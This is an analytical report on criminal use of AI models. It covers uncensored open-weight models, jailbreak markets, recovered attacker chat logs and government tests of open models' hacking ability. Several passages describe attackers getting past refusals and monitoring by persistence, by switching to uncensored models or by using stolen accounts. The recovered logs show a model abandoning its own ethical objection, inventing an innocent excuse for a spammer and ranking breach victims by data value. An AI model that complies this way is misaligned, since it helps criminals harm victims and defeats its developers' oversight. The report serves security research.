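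In most of the other cases, ReliaQuest inferred the use of AI from what the attackers left behind. *How AI Is Used in Practice* describes a campaign with thousands of phishing pages that imitated booking websites. Victims saw polished English and a support chat full of emoji, while the error messages hidden in the code were in Russian. The company's analysts say no single clue of this kind is definitive. A criminal could instead have bought the English text or copied it from a real website.

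The evidence for AI-written malware is similar. Several malicious programs, including a password stealer that ReliaQuest links to ShinyHunters, were full of explanatory comments, as was the zero-day exploit that Google reported in May. Another piece of malware hid its real instructions under thousands of meaningless lines that the analysts think a model wrote.

Part of the evidence that North Korea's fake remote workers use AI is a change in how they apply for jobs. These workers get jobs at Western companies under false names and send their pay home. They used to apply for many jobs with the same identity, but now they often invent a new one for each application. ReliaQuest has "moderate confidence" that AI explains the change, because a model can produce a CV and a portfolio in minutes. Employers' growing awareness of the scheme probably contributed too, since it made old identities riskier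 to reuse.

Some of the most striking figures describe ordinary automation. ReliaQuest (2026) announced that attackers had deployed AI-assisted web shells, small programs for controlling a hacked web server, in 60 seconds. In the study itself, 60 seconds is the shortest time between an intruder uploading a web shell and running the first command through it. The analysts think that AI may have helped write the web shells and that conventional scripts did the rest, as they have for years.

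These incidents are reasonable evidence that AI has made familiar crimes easier to commit. They don't show whether criminals are leaving closed models, because none of them shows which model the attackers used or whether it had refused any of their requests.

### What forum users say they want

ReliaQuest draws on forum posts in which users complained that guardrails kept interrupting their work. One wrote of OpenAI's models that "their censorship gets stronger and stronger with each update". In some threads, users only collected and ranked uncensored models. The company's analysts conclude that criminals want a model that complies and stays on task, and that many will accept weaker results to get one.

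The study says that criminals' preference "appears to be shifting" towards uncensored open-weight models, while the announcement says that it "has shifted". The more cautious version fits the evidence better, because the study quotes selected posts and doesn't count how many people held each view. Some posts also suggest that demand for closed models continues. After one user argued that the only stable option was an account intended for vetted security professionals, several others asked how to get one, and one claimed to have already paid $500. ReliaQuest could not fully verify that such accounts were for sale, but someone willing to pay that much for a less restricted closed model evidently doesn't think a free open-weight model is good enough.

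The Russian security company BI.ZONE analysed more than 7,400 AI-related posts on underground sites for *Dark AI* (2026). Over 77 percent were about getting around the restrictions of public models, and another 22 percent were about uncensored models. These shares are a poor measure of preference for closed models, because people have to keep asking for new jailbreaks, whereas a downloaded model keeps working.

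### Why a weaker model can be more useful

A small chance of refusal can matter a lot in a long job. Suppose the gang that robbed Calder Fittings gives an agent a 20-step job, and at each step there is an independent 5 percent chance that the model refuses and the job ends. Even if the model makes no mistakes, its chance of finishing is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. A weaker model that never refuses but has a 3 percent chance of ruining the job at each step would finish about 54 percent of the time. If that chance were 8 percent, the weaker model would finish only about 19 percent of the time, and the gang would do better with the stronger model despite its refusals.

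The numbers in this illustration are invented, and its assumptions often fail. A refusal seldom has to end a job. Aur0ra's hackers got past almost all the refusals they met, and if the gang in the illustration got past nine in ten, it would finish about 90 percent of its jobs.

Refusals aren't independent. Models refuse some kinds of request almost every time and others hardly ever. The same average of 5 percent could mean that the model always refuses one step in every job, so no job finishes. It could also mean that the model refuses every step of one job in 20 and the other 95 percent are unaffected. A criminal who wants ransomware faces something like the first case, while one who wants help sorting files may never be refused.

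The calculation also leaves out bans. A refusal stops one of the gang's jobs at most, but a ban stops everything it is running on that account, and the gang may also lose its records of earlier work. A gang that runs its own model avoids both bans and monitoring. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found that forum users gave avoiding bans, monitoring and moderation as reasons for running their own models.

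Either a criminal chatbot or an uncensored model can be cheaper, depending on the hardware the model needs. ThreatDown's *Cybercrime in the age of AI* compares a chatbot at $50 a week with an uncensored model that is free to download and calls this an easy decision, but it leaves out the cost of hardware. Forum users quoted by Check Point Research put the cost of a capable private system at $5,000 to $50,000, and even the lower figure would pay for almost two years of the chatbot. Smaller models can run on an ordinary laptop at little extra cost, but they are generally the least capable.

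Attackers can use more than one model. The exploit_agent system that Google found was connected to both commercial and locally run models. An attacker who combines them can use the stronger model for most of the work and switch to a weaker one only when the stronger one refuses. Guardrails would then still reduce the quality of the most harmful steps, but they would interrupt far fewer jobs than in the illustration.

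### A market in rented models

Many criminals would rather pay somebody else to deal with the hardware and the models' refusals. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes a market with subscriptions, customer support and several price tiers, much like the market for legitimate software but far less stable. Sellers often disappear or change their names, and some take the money and deliver nothing. The company's researchers think criminals at the cheap end of the market often default to free tools and stolen access to legitimate AI services.

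Few sellers seem to have trained their own model. According to ThreatDown, most supposedly criminal AI is a jailbroken mainstream model, access to a legitimate service resold at a markup, or a fake. Its researchers examined four storefronts and found that they relied on legitimate companies for models, hosting or other services. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) reports that one of them promised "no filters, no guardrails" but ran on rented access to Grok, xAI's model. Google had found much the same about Xanthorox.

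Brand names mean little in this market, as WormGPT shows. A 23-year-old Portuguese programmer created the original. In August 2023, Krebs on Security (2023) reported that the service had started adding restrictions because customers were trying to use it for ransomware and phishing. The programmer closed it that month, and Rapid7's researchers say the products now sold as WormGPT share no code with it.

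Other sellers do seem to use open-weight models. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, describes a subscription service that appeared on a forum in August 2026 as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. The seller claimed to have a proprietary model, but Sophos thinks, with low confidence, that it was an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When the researchers asked for simple malware, the cheapest version of the service wrote some, though they did not check whether it worked. A service built on an open-weight model can last longer than one built on a jailbreak, because no developer can patch it.

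Unofficial resellers also sell ordinary access to closed models, and not only to criminals. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) attributes the growth of these resellers partly to researchers and students who can't afford the official prices or live where the developers don't offer their models. Buyers can't be sure they are getting the model they paid for, and they give up their privacy to the reseller. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* reports that the operator of one such service can see everything its customers type. A criminal who uses the service to avoid Anthropic's monitoring therefore gives a record of the crime to an operator who may also be dishonest.

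The table gives some of the prices that sellers advertised in 2026.

| What the seller offered | Advertised price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription to an uncensored model | $6 to $990 a month | BI.ZONE |
| A chatbot using the WormGPT name | $15 or $50 a month | ReliaQuest |
| Resold access to Claude | 5 to 15 percent of the official price | The Hacker News |
| An account meant for vetted defenders | $140, rising to $600 | ReliaQuest |
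| A custom-built AI system | $1,500 to more than $8,000 | ReliaQuest |

These are asking prices, and nobody knows how many people paid them. The seller in Markovic's example asked $35 to $75 a month on the forum but $22 to about $47 on the service's own website. Still, the low end of the range suggests that subscription prices keep few criminals from trying AI, though it is much less certain what they get for their money.

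### Counting models and downloads

Thousands of uncensored models are free to download. ThreatDown's *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime* (2026) counted 6,644 models advertised as guardrail-free on a large public platform. Users downloaded them more than 22 million times in the 30 days to 4 July 2026.

The researchers searched the platform for five terms that publishers use to signal that a model won't refuse requests, and found 15,865 uploads. Many were copies of the same model in different formats, so the researchers merged those entries. They did not test whether the models refused requests, so the count could include models that still refuse many of them. It also leaves out any uncensored model whose publisher used none of the five terms.

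The supply of uncensored models has grown. ThreatDown counted 89 new models in October 2025, 822 in April 2026 and 611 in June. WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, reported in May that the platform listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024.

But the download count doesn't establish the title's link to "a new era of cybercrime". It doesn't show how many people downloaded the models, because a company's servers may fetch the same model every time they start up. It doesn't show how much the models are used either, because one person may try a model once and delete it, while a criminal may use a single copy for years. If one download in a thousand was for a cyberattack, that would be 22,000 of the 22 million, and if it was one in a million, that would be 22. ThreatDown's data don't show which rate is closer to the truth.

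Hacking appears to be a minority use of uncensored models. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 such models and sorted them by their publishers' declared purposes. Only 413, or about 4 percent, mentioned offensive security, while 3,446 were for erotic or other adult role-play. The largest group offered uncensored content in general. They also found 52 websites that ran on uncensored models. Ten offered help with hacking or malicious code, and 37 offered adult role-play.

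Somebody could use a general-purpose model to write malware however its publisher describes it, and a criminal has little reason to announce doing so. On the other hand, Lin and colleagues defined "uncensored" broadly. The most popular model in their count, with almost 20 million downloads, was a general-purpose model whose developer had released it without moderation. Most of the people who downloaded it were probably not looking for a model without guardrails.

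10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 1,643 public applications that used or recommended an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37 percent, and security tools and document-processing programs 16 percent each. The researchers classified 25 percent of the applications as explicitly malicious, a much higher share than Lin and colleagues' figure for models might suggest. However, this category covered fraud and any content that specifically exploited the lack of guardrails, as well as hacking. Only nine applications were dedicated malware generators.

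The 25 percent figure is also rough, because 10a Labs had an AI model classify the applications and did not compare its answers with human judgements. The study covers only code that people chose to publish, so it probably misses gangs that connected an uncensored model to their own tools, and it may include "hacking" chatbots that nobody used.

More models don't necessarily mean more use. 10a Labs found that the number of new applications began to rise quickly in mid-2025, several months before the surge in new models. The researchers think programmers responded mainly to models becoming easier to install. Most criminals presumably need only one or two models that work, so thousands more make little difference to them.

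People also have innocent reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Novelists may want to write violent scenes, and security professionals run into refusals when they test their employers' systems. Lin and colleagues found 390 uncensored models that offered medical advice or information on anatomy, subjects on which a cautious model may refuse ordinary questions.

### Novices are often disappointed

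Tests by BI.ZONE suggest that refusals aren't the main thing holding novices back. Its specialists tried the most popular uncensored models and found that none could produce a ready-to-use tool. The best scripts had a sound overall structure, but critical parts were broken or only partly worked, and the worst scripts didn't run. Oleg Skulkin, the company's head of threat intelligence, concluded that these models can save experienced attackers time on routine programming but can't make up for a novice's lack of skill.

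This is an inference from the quality of the code, since BI.ZONE didn't observe novices using the models. It is reasonable, and it agrees with the complaints that Hughes and colleagues found on the forums. But BI.ZONE says that code from jailbroken public models also usually contained errors and failed to run, so a novice who switched to an uncensored model may have had broken scripts both before and after.

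BI.ZONE's broader claim that even the most advanced models could not carry out an attack autonomously was soon contradicted by the criminal whose agents attacked online retailers, starting the following month. That criminal's agents could try again after a failure, whereas a novice who asks a chatbot for a script gets one attempt and has to find the mistakes alone. A fair test of what uncensored models can do for novices would need to run the models inside a coding agent.

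### Why many attackers stay with closed models

More experienced criminals also had doubts. In early 2026, Check Point Research found criminals at every skill level exploring self-hosted models, but the results rarely matched their hopes. Forum users admitted that the models made things up, and few seemed to have carried out the ambitious retraining plans they discussed. One vendor of attack tools called running a model locally "more of a burden than something productive" and said that commercial models were still useful despite their restrictions.

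The most impressive malware in the digest was made with a commercial AI tool. In January 2026 Check Point revealed VoidLink, a set of programs for controlling compromised Linux computers. Files the developer had left exposed showed that one person had produced more than 88,000 lines of code with the paid version of an AI programming tool from ByteDance, and had a first working version within about a week. Check Point's analysts had at first thought a team had spent months on it. The developer already knew a lot about security and gave the AI detailed written plans. An uncensored model would have removed the risk of refusal, but it might not have been able to follow those plans.

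VoidLink is one unusual case, and Check Point's evidence comes from January and February, before the spring surge in uncensored models. Forum users may have become keener on open-weight models by the time ReliaQuest published its study in June. But any such change was still limited in July, when Aaron Walton of the security company Expel said in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, and that open models required considerable expertise and computing power. In August, Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported that attackers whose logs were recovered had also mostly used closed models.

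ReliaQuest, ThreatDown, BI.ZONE, Check Point, Rapid7, Sophos and Expel all sell security products or services, so they benefit when customers worry about criminals with AI. ReliaQuest follows its accounts of incidents with descriptions of its own detection tools, and ThreatDown tells companies that they have six months to prepare. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with the firms' more dramatic claims. It also makes their less alarming findings somewhat more credible, because they have little to gain from reporting that criminals' models produce broken scripts.

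ReliaQuest reasonably argues that guardrails are worth having even though criminals can switch models, because those who switch get a worse one. Guardrails can therefore hinder a gang even if the gang keeps operating. How much they hinder it depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Switching mostly hurts criminals who need the best model available, while someone who only wants a plausible invoice to send to a clerk loses almost nothing.

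## Chat logs recovered from attackers' computers

Coding agents usually log each session on the computer where they run, including what the user typed and which commands the agent carried out. Some attackers leave these logs where outsiders can find them. Cisco's threat intelligence team, Talos, studied a large collection of them and concluded in August 2026 that guardrails "did not provide much protection". OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June 2026, describes one attacker whose AI agents recorded only ten policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions. These logs are the most direct evidence that guardrails fail during real attacks, but they come only from attackers careless enough to expose them.

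### What the attackers left behind

Nick Biasini, a senior technical leader at Talos, told Axios that the attackers had put the material online by mistake. It includes prompt histories from Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex. For some attackers, Talos also recovered the standing instructions they had written for an agent, the tools it built and the data those tools collected. From these records, Talos can see whether a tool worked, which the company that runs the model often can't.

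Talos doesn't say how many attackers the collection covers or how many requests the models refused, so its statements about what most attackers managed are the judgement of people who read the logs and can't be turned into a failure rate. Some of the people in the logs may not have been attackers. Many described their work as security testing, and Talos often couldn't tell whether they had permission. One was working through the rules of a real bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws, and seemed to be a legitimate researcher.

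Attackers who expose their own files are probably less competent on average than those who don't, so the logs may understate what AI can do for the best ones. But able hackers also make mistakes, and Talos found some whose tools it calls "astonishing". The choice of AI tool may be a bigger source of bias. Talos explains that these prompt logs come from cloud-based models. An attacker who worries about being watched has good reason to avoid closed models and to clean up afterwards, both of which make that attacker less likely to appear in the logs.

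The logs may also make guardrails look weaker than they are, because someone who gives up after a refusal in the first five minutes leaves almost nothing compared with the months of files that may build up when a model keeps helping.

*INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026), by the security company SOCRadar, describes AI-driven intrusions by affiliates of two ransomware groups, criminals who carry out attacks with a group's software. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that SOCRadar found the messages on seven exposed servers, along with stolen passwords and 46 versions of the program that locks victims' files.

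### Three operators who couldn't program well

Three of Talos's cases involve people who relied on AI to write software for them. They differed a lot in what else they knew.

| Operator | Programming skill | Other skills | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of a traffic-flooding network | Very little | Few apparent | A basic working tool and nearly 2,000 hijacked televisions |
| Bulk mailer | Novice to intermediate | Intermediate to advanced at running mail systems | A large but unreliable mailing platform |
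| French-speaking credential thief | Novice to intermediate | Intermediate at running servers and intrusions | Data from 54 systems |

The operator of the traffic-flooding network wanted software that would make many hijacked devices send traffic to a target until the target stopped responding. The model asked some questions about the purpose and then wrote the software. The operator knew what the software should do but, judging by the questions in the log, had little idea how it worked. When devices failed to connect properly, the operator could only ask the model for fixes, which it became less and less willing to provide. Talos thinks the operator already controlled the televisions, and it reports no attack that used the software.

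The bulk mailer had a list of tens of millions of email addresses, many of them old or apparently taken from other companies' customers. To find out which addresses still worked, the mailer sent them real messages and recorded which ones arrived. The case is closer to spam than to a break-in, but it is useful because the mailer was an expert in every part of the work except the programming. AI built the databases, the sending software and the dashboards, often from instructions as short as "u do it".

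The platform never worked properly. Throughout the recorded period, its messages failed a check that email providers use to confirm who sent them, and Gmail eventually limited how many it would accept. The mailer noticed that some of the dashboard's statistics were impossible, including a report that all 2,050 messages in a batch had been delivered, but someone with less experience might have believed them. In much of the log, the AI is looking for faults that its own earlier changes had caused.

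The French-speaking thief used AI to build a system that found servers vulnerable to React2Shell, a serious flaw in widely used web software, and copied passwords, access keys and source code from them. The thief started from exploit code that others had published, and Talos saw no sign of original research. AI's main contribution was combining that code with a fast scanner and software for sorting what it found. The system had wrong labels, duplicated code and features that didn't work as intended, but it was good enough to steal data.

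According to Axios, the thief scanned 9,180 machines, the same number as on the target list that Talos recovered. Talos counted the 54 victims from file names. That is about one machine in 170, but the rate is a poor measure of the quality of the AI's work, because many machines on the list may not have had the flaw. The true number of victims could also be higher, since the thief wrote notes about a list of 90 million web addresses and large quantities of data from earlier work.

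Another attacker got much further with the same flaw. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes a server from which the attacker, with Claude Code's help, scanned millions of targets and exploited more than 900. The attacker then checked the stolen data and focused on selected victims.

None of the three operators Talos studied could have written their software alone, at least not quickly, but they might still have committed the same offences without AI. Criminals sold traffic-flooding tools long before ChatGPT, and the French speaker could have run the public exploit code by hand against fewer targets. The clearest effect of AI was to give people custom software without a programmer. That software was more useful to those who could recognise a bad result, which is why the mailer and the thief got further than the operator controlling the hijacked televisions.

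### Refusals that came too late

Attackers in Talos's logs got past many refusals without any technical sophistication, and they did so with models from different companies. Biasini told Axios that he had hoped the models would offer more protection, but he said in IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* that it was hard to see how to support legitimate security testers while keeping criminals out.

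Some refusals held but came too late to matter much. The model that built the traffic-flooding tool eventually refused to continue, and kept refusing however often the operator argued, but by then the operator had a copy of the basic tool. If the model had refused at the start, the operator would have had to find another model, buy a tool or give up. The late refusal only stopped the operator from improving the tool and made every repair slow. That still hinders an operator who can't read the code, but it would hardly bother a competent programmer.

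Such refusals are hard to make earlier because a model learns what a project is for as the work goes on. Talos thinks this model probably refused because of how many devices were connecting. A developer could still treat a late refusal as a reason to examine the account, then close it and look for the customer's other accounts. Talos does not report that anyone did so here.

The model failed differently in the bulk mailer's case. It correctly described the plan as "phishing-adjacent" and explained what was wrong with it, but later dropped the objection and concluded that "the ethical question evaporates", although nothing about the mailing had changed. It also supplied an innocent explanation for the names of the address lists, one that the mailer had never offered and that contradicted the mailer's own descriptions elsewhere.

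Talos also found refusals that prevented particular actions. One model refused to run someone else's exploit against a live website without written permission or to make a form for stealing passwords. The same Portuguese-speaking operator got help with password attacks in other sessions. Another operator's model agreed to confirm flaws in a company's systems but refused to change anything in them. Talos noticed that models often required proof of permission from people who appeared to be novices with only a vague idea of what they wanted.

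By contrast, Talos found almost no refusals in the records of Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran whole intrusions unattended and compromised several targets, mainly in Southeast Asia. Its operators were far more skilled. This fits Hughes and colleagues' finding that guardrails mostly hinder novices, but Talos has too few examples to measure the difference.

Even when guardrails did not stop a model from helping, its attempts sometimes failed because of ordinary technical difficulties. The Portuguese-speaking operator's agent tried about 1.9 million passwords against one site, and none worked. An assistant working for a Chinese-speaking operator carried out more than 4,200 actions and found a way to watch recordings from live surveillance cameras without an account, but it failed to take over a server.

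### The attacker who switched models

Talos describes only one attacker who left a restricted model for an uncensored one. The attacker, a Spanish speaker, was looking for flaws in Telegram Mini Apps, small programs that run inside the messaging service, to steal cryptocurrency. The restricted model refused to help. After spending a lot of time trying to change its answer, the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly.

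The attacker guided the new model through the first tests and then let it work through a list of targets by itself. In at least one case it copied an app's database, with records of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets, and prepared a withdrawal. Talos does not say whether the money was moved.

The refusals therefore delayed this attacker but didn't prevent the data thefts. The case also shows that an uncensored model running inside an agent can do more than write the broken scripts that BI.ZONE's testers got. But the apps had elementary flaws, such as a developer's shortcut that let anyone skip the login, and the same model might have achieved much less against a well-defended company.

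### Ten policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions

OALABS Research got its logs from a hacked server where an attacker had installed AI agents. The server's owner, a friend of the analysts, noticed the intrusion and downloaded the attacker's working files before cleaning up. The files documented breaches of at least 14 companies. The attacker did most of the work with Claude Opus 4.5 and made limited use of Codex with a version of GPT-5.2.

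Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that Claude recorded nine policy violations and Codex one. Most of these blocks came when the attacker wanted help making money from the stolen data, after the agents had already helped to break in and copy it. The attacker got past most of the blocks and eventually obtained a list of ways to profit, including extortion. Claude also ranked the victims by how much their data might be worth.

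These refusals came late too, because the request that revealed the attacker's intent came at the end of the job. Professional testers also look for exposed services and exploit known flaws, but they don't need to know how much a client's data would sell for.

Ten violations in 1,000 sessions would be a rate of about 1 percent, but the count probably leaves out some refusals. VPN Central reports that Codex declined several kinds of request, including one to scan a live target without permission, yet only one violation was recorded for it. The number of attacker sessions is also uncertain. OALABS attributes all the sessions to the attacker, but the Claude installation was stolen from a software developer and still contained records of the developer's own projects.

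The theft may have made the attacker harder to notice. Somebody broke into the developer's server on 2 February 2026 and copied the whole installation two weeks later. The logs show the developer and the attacker using the same copy of Claude, so Anthropic would have seen a customer who had spent months designing websites. However, a sudden change from web design to hacking might have made the attacker easier to notice.

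Help Net Security's account includes no response from Anthropic or OpenAI, so it isn't known whether either company had noticed the attacker. In its September report, Anthropic describes a similar abuse by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, who stole a company's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The email security company Paubox reported another incident, in which Anthropic detected stolen Claude logins, signed the affected customers out and refunded fraudulent charges.

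OALABS thinks the attacker had little skill. The instructions were often vague, and the agent chose the methods, wrote the exploits and ran them. The attacker also asked Claude to edit a CV that included the attacker's full name. This case appears to conflict with Talos's view that novices get poor results, but Talos's novices mostly wanted tools that somebody then had to maintain. This attacker had an agent attack one company after another and could move on when an attack failed. The logs don't show that the attacker made any money. AI may have enabled a beginner to break into companies, but not to run a criminal business or stay anonymous.

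Both models were at least a generation old by June, and newer guardrails may do better. Anthropic says its guardrails greatly reduce the ability of its Fable and Mythos models to carry out harmful cyber tasks. But attackers have found models they can jailbreak. SOCRadar's *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026) reports that one attacker's jailbroken agent took over 1,093 servers running Metabase, a data analysis program, and breached public bodies in four weeks.

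### Why the logs differ from the forums

The attackers in Talos's study, like Aur0ra, mostly used closed models, yet forum users constantly complain about refusals and recommend uncensored models to each other. Part of the difference comes from where researchers look. Searching exposed servers for files left behind by Claude Code and Codex will mainly turn up people who use those tools. In *AI Is Finding Bugs Faster. Now What?*, an episode of the Beers with Talos podcast, Biasini and his colleagues discussed why attackers hunting for vulnerabilities might prefer models they run themselves. If many do, most of them would be missing from these logs.

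Forum users and attackers also make different requests. A forum user who tells a chatbot to write ransomware will usually be refused and may complain about it. An attacker who asks an agent to check which services a server exposes is more likely to get help, because the request is dual-use. Most steps of an intrusion are more like the second request, so an attacker can use a closed model for much of the work even if it would refuse to write ransomware.

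The same criminals may also use closed models while looking for alternatives. KELA (2026), a threat intelligence company, studied leaked chats from the gang The Gentlemen and found members using language models to look up technical details. One member recommended an uncensored model to the others. Another suggested renting computing power and running an open-weight model to sort through hundreds of gigabytes of stolen files. That member may have wanted to avoid sending so much stolen data to an American company, rather than to get around refusals.

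OALABS thinks attackers could probably repeat the intrusions in its logs with a less restrictive model such as Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, attackers have stayed with closed models because those models are convenient and still fulfill most of their requests, and stricter guardrails might mainly lead more of them to switch to less restrictive ones.

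## How close open-weight models are to closed ones in hacking

OALABS may be right that attackers could do the same work with a less restrictive model, but that depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A newer AISI test, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), suggests that the lag has since stayed about the same while open-weight models have become much more capable. AISI ran these tests in undefended simulated networks, so the results are better for comparing models than for predicting what a model could do to a well-defended company.

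### Reading a lag off test scores

To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, testers give the same tasks to a new open-weight model and to a series of closed models. They find the closed model that scored about the same and count the months between the two release dates. For example, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on AISI's short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 came out in February, so the lag was four months.

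A lag in months doesn't measure how much better the closed models are, because four months can cover a very large difference in ability when closed models improve quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and was well behind both, yet its lag was shorter than that of the open-weight models of 2025.

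The lag also applies only to the day an open-weight model comes out, and it grows until someone releases a better one. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the other open-weight model in AISI's comparison, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. If V4-Pro was the best downloadable model in early June, attackers who relied on downloads were more than six months behind closed models.

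A Lyptus Research study using 291 tasks estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by about 5.7 months (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). It also found that the length of the hacking tasks models could do, measured by how long a human would need, had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Together, these figures imply that open-weight models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could. The study's newest models were from early 2026, so it doesn't cover the jumps in April.

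### Short tasks and a 32-step attack

AISI used two kinds of test in July. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website, breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI sorted them by the experience a person would need: 18 for people with technical training but little knowledge of security, 25 for apprentices with one to three years' experience, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years, and eight for experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 at all four levels, although eight tasks is a small sample for comparing models at expert level.

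The other kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated network that experts build with deliberate weaknesses. *The Last Ones*, the range for which AISI published detailed results, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts inside the network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

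GLM-5.2 did worse here than on the short tasks. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. The estimated lag of four to seven months therefore applies to the best open-weight model, and others can be further behind.

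AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives evidence for the second explanation. It reports that GLM-5.2 had about as much technical depth as Opus 4.6 on short tasks, but solved none of the multi-stage attacks in CyScenarioBench. The model often got through the early stages but failed to build on them.

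The lack of active defenders limits the test more as a predictor of real attacks than as a measure of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, since every model faces the same undefended network. But if closed models are also better at staying hidden, the test would understate the lag because it doesn't measure that skill.

Open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Someone could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts would help only if some got past the point where the model usually stalls. On short tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. AISI did not use the developers' own services for the open-weight models, and a criminal who bought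 the hardware would have quite different costs.

### The American assessment of GLM-5.2

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately and reached a similar conclusion. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was probably the most capable open-weight one at hacking when it came out, with abilities similar to Opus 4.6's. It was still well behind the best closed models. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a complete exploit for known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and Mythos Preview 57 percent.

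CAISI combines results from several tests with a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the set of abilities and difficulties that best explains all the results, which lets it compare models even if they haven't all taken the same tests. On its published scale, a 400-point gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. That would raise a model's chance of success on a task from 50 percent (even odds) to 91 percent (ten to one).

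This makes a lag easy to measure, because one can look up when a closed model first had the same ability. But the formula gives each model only one ability value, so it can't describe a model that is good at short tasks and poor at long ones, as GLM-5.2 seems to be. GLM-5.2's four-month lag on CAISI's scale may therefore be a better measure of how far it trails in single exploits than in whole intrusions.

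CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on 30 requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added publicly known jailbreaks, but it never refused on ten exploit-writing tasks from ExploitBench. As Linder and colleagues would expect, the difference seems to be that the exploit-writing tasks stated no openly malicious purpose.

CAISI calls these results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own hardware can also remove its refusals. When comparing abilities, CAISI tested the leading closed models with their outer safeguards, such as classifiers, switched off, and attackers can't normally get those versions. If a closed model's classifiers reliably block a request, a somewhat weaker open-weight model may already be the best one an attacker can use for it.

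### Kimi K3 and the gap in exploit writing

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, a month after GLM-5.2. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in.

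Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports a similar improvement, with Kimi K3 becoming the first open-weight model to solve a CyScenarioBench attack. No publicly tested model had solved one by the end of 2025, and closed models began solving them in early 2026.

Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits. The most serious result on ExploitBench is an exploit that lets the attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did on an average of 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, could explain the difference. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced attack requests, so a developer who collected Claude's answers would get few exploits to train on.

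If this were the whole explanation, classifiers on closed models would also slow the spread of exploit writing to open models. Z.ai's next open-weight model gave reason to doubt that they could slow it for long.

### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of the improvement came from further training. This training included practice at finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model became better at writing exploits than Z.ai had intended. A developer can therefore teach a model to write exploits without copying the skill from a closed model, and may do so partly by accident.

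The table gives the scores that Z.ai published.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known vulnerabilities | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: progress towards a full exploit | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
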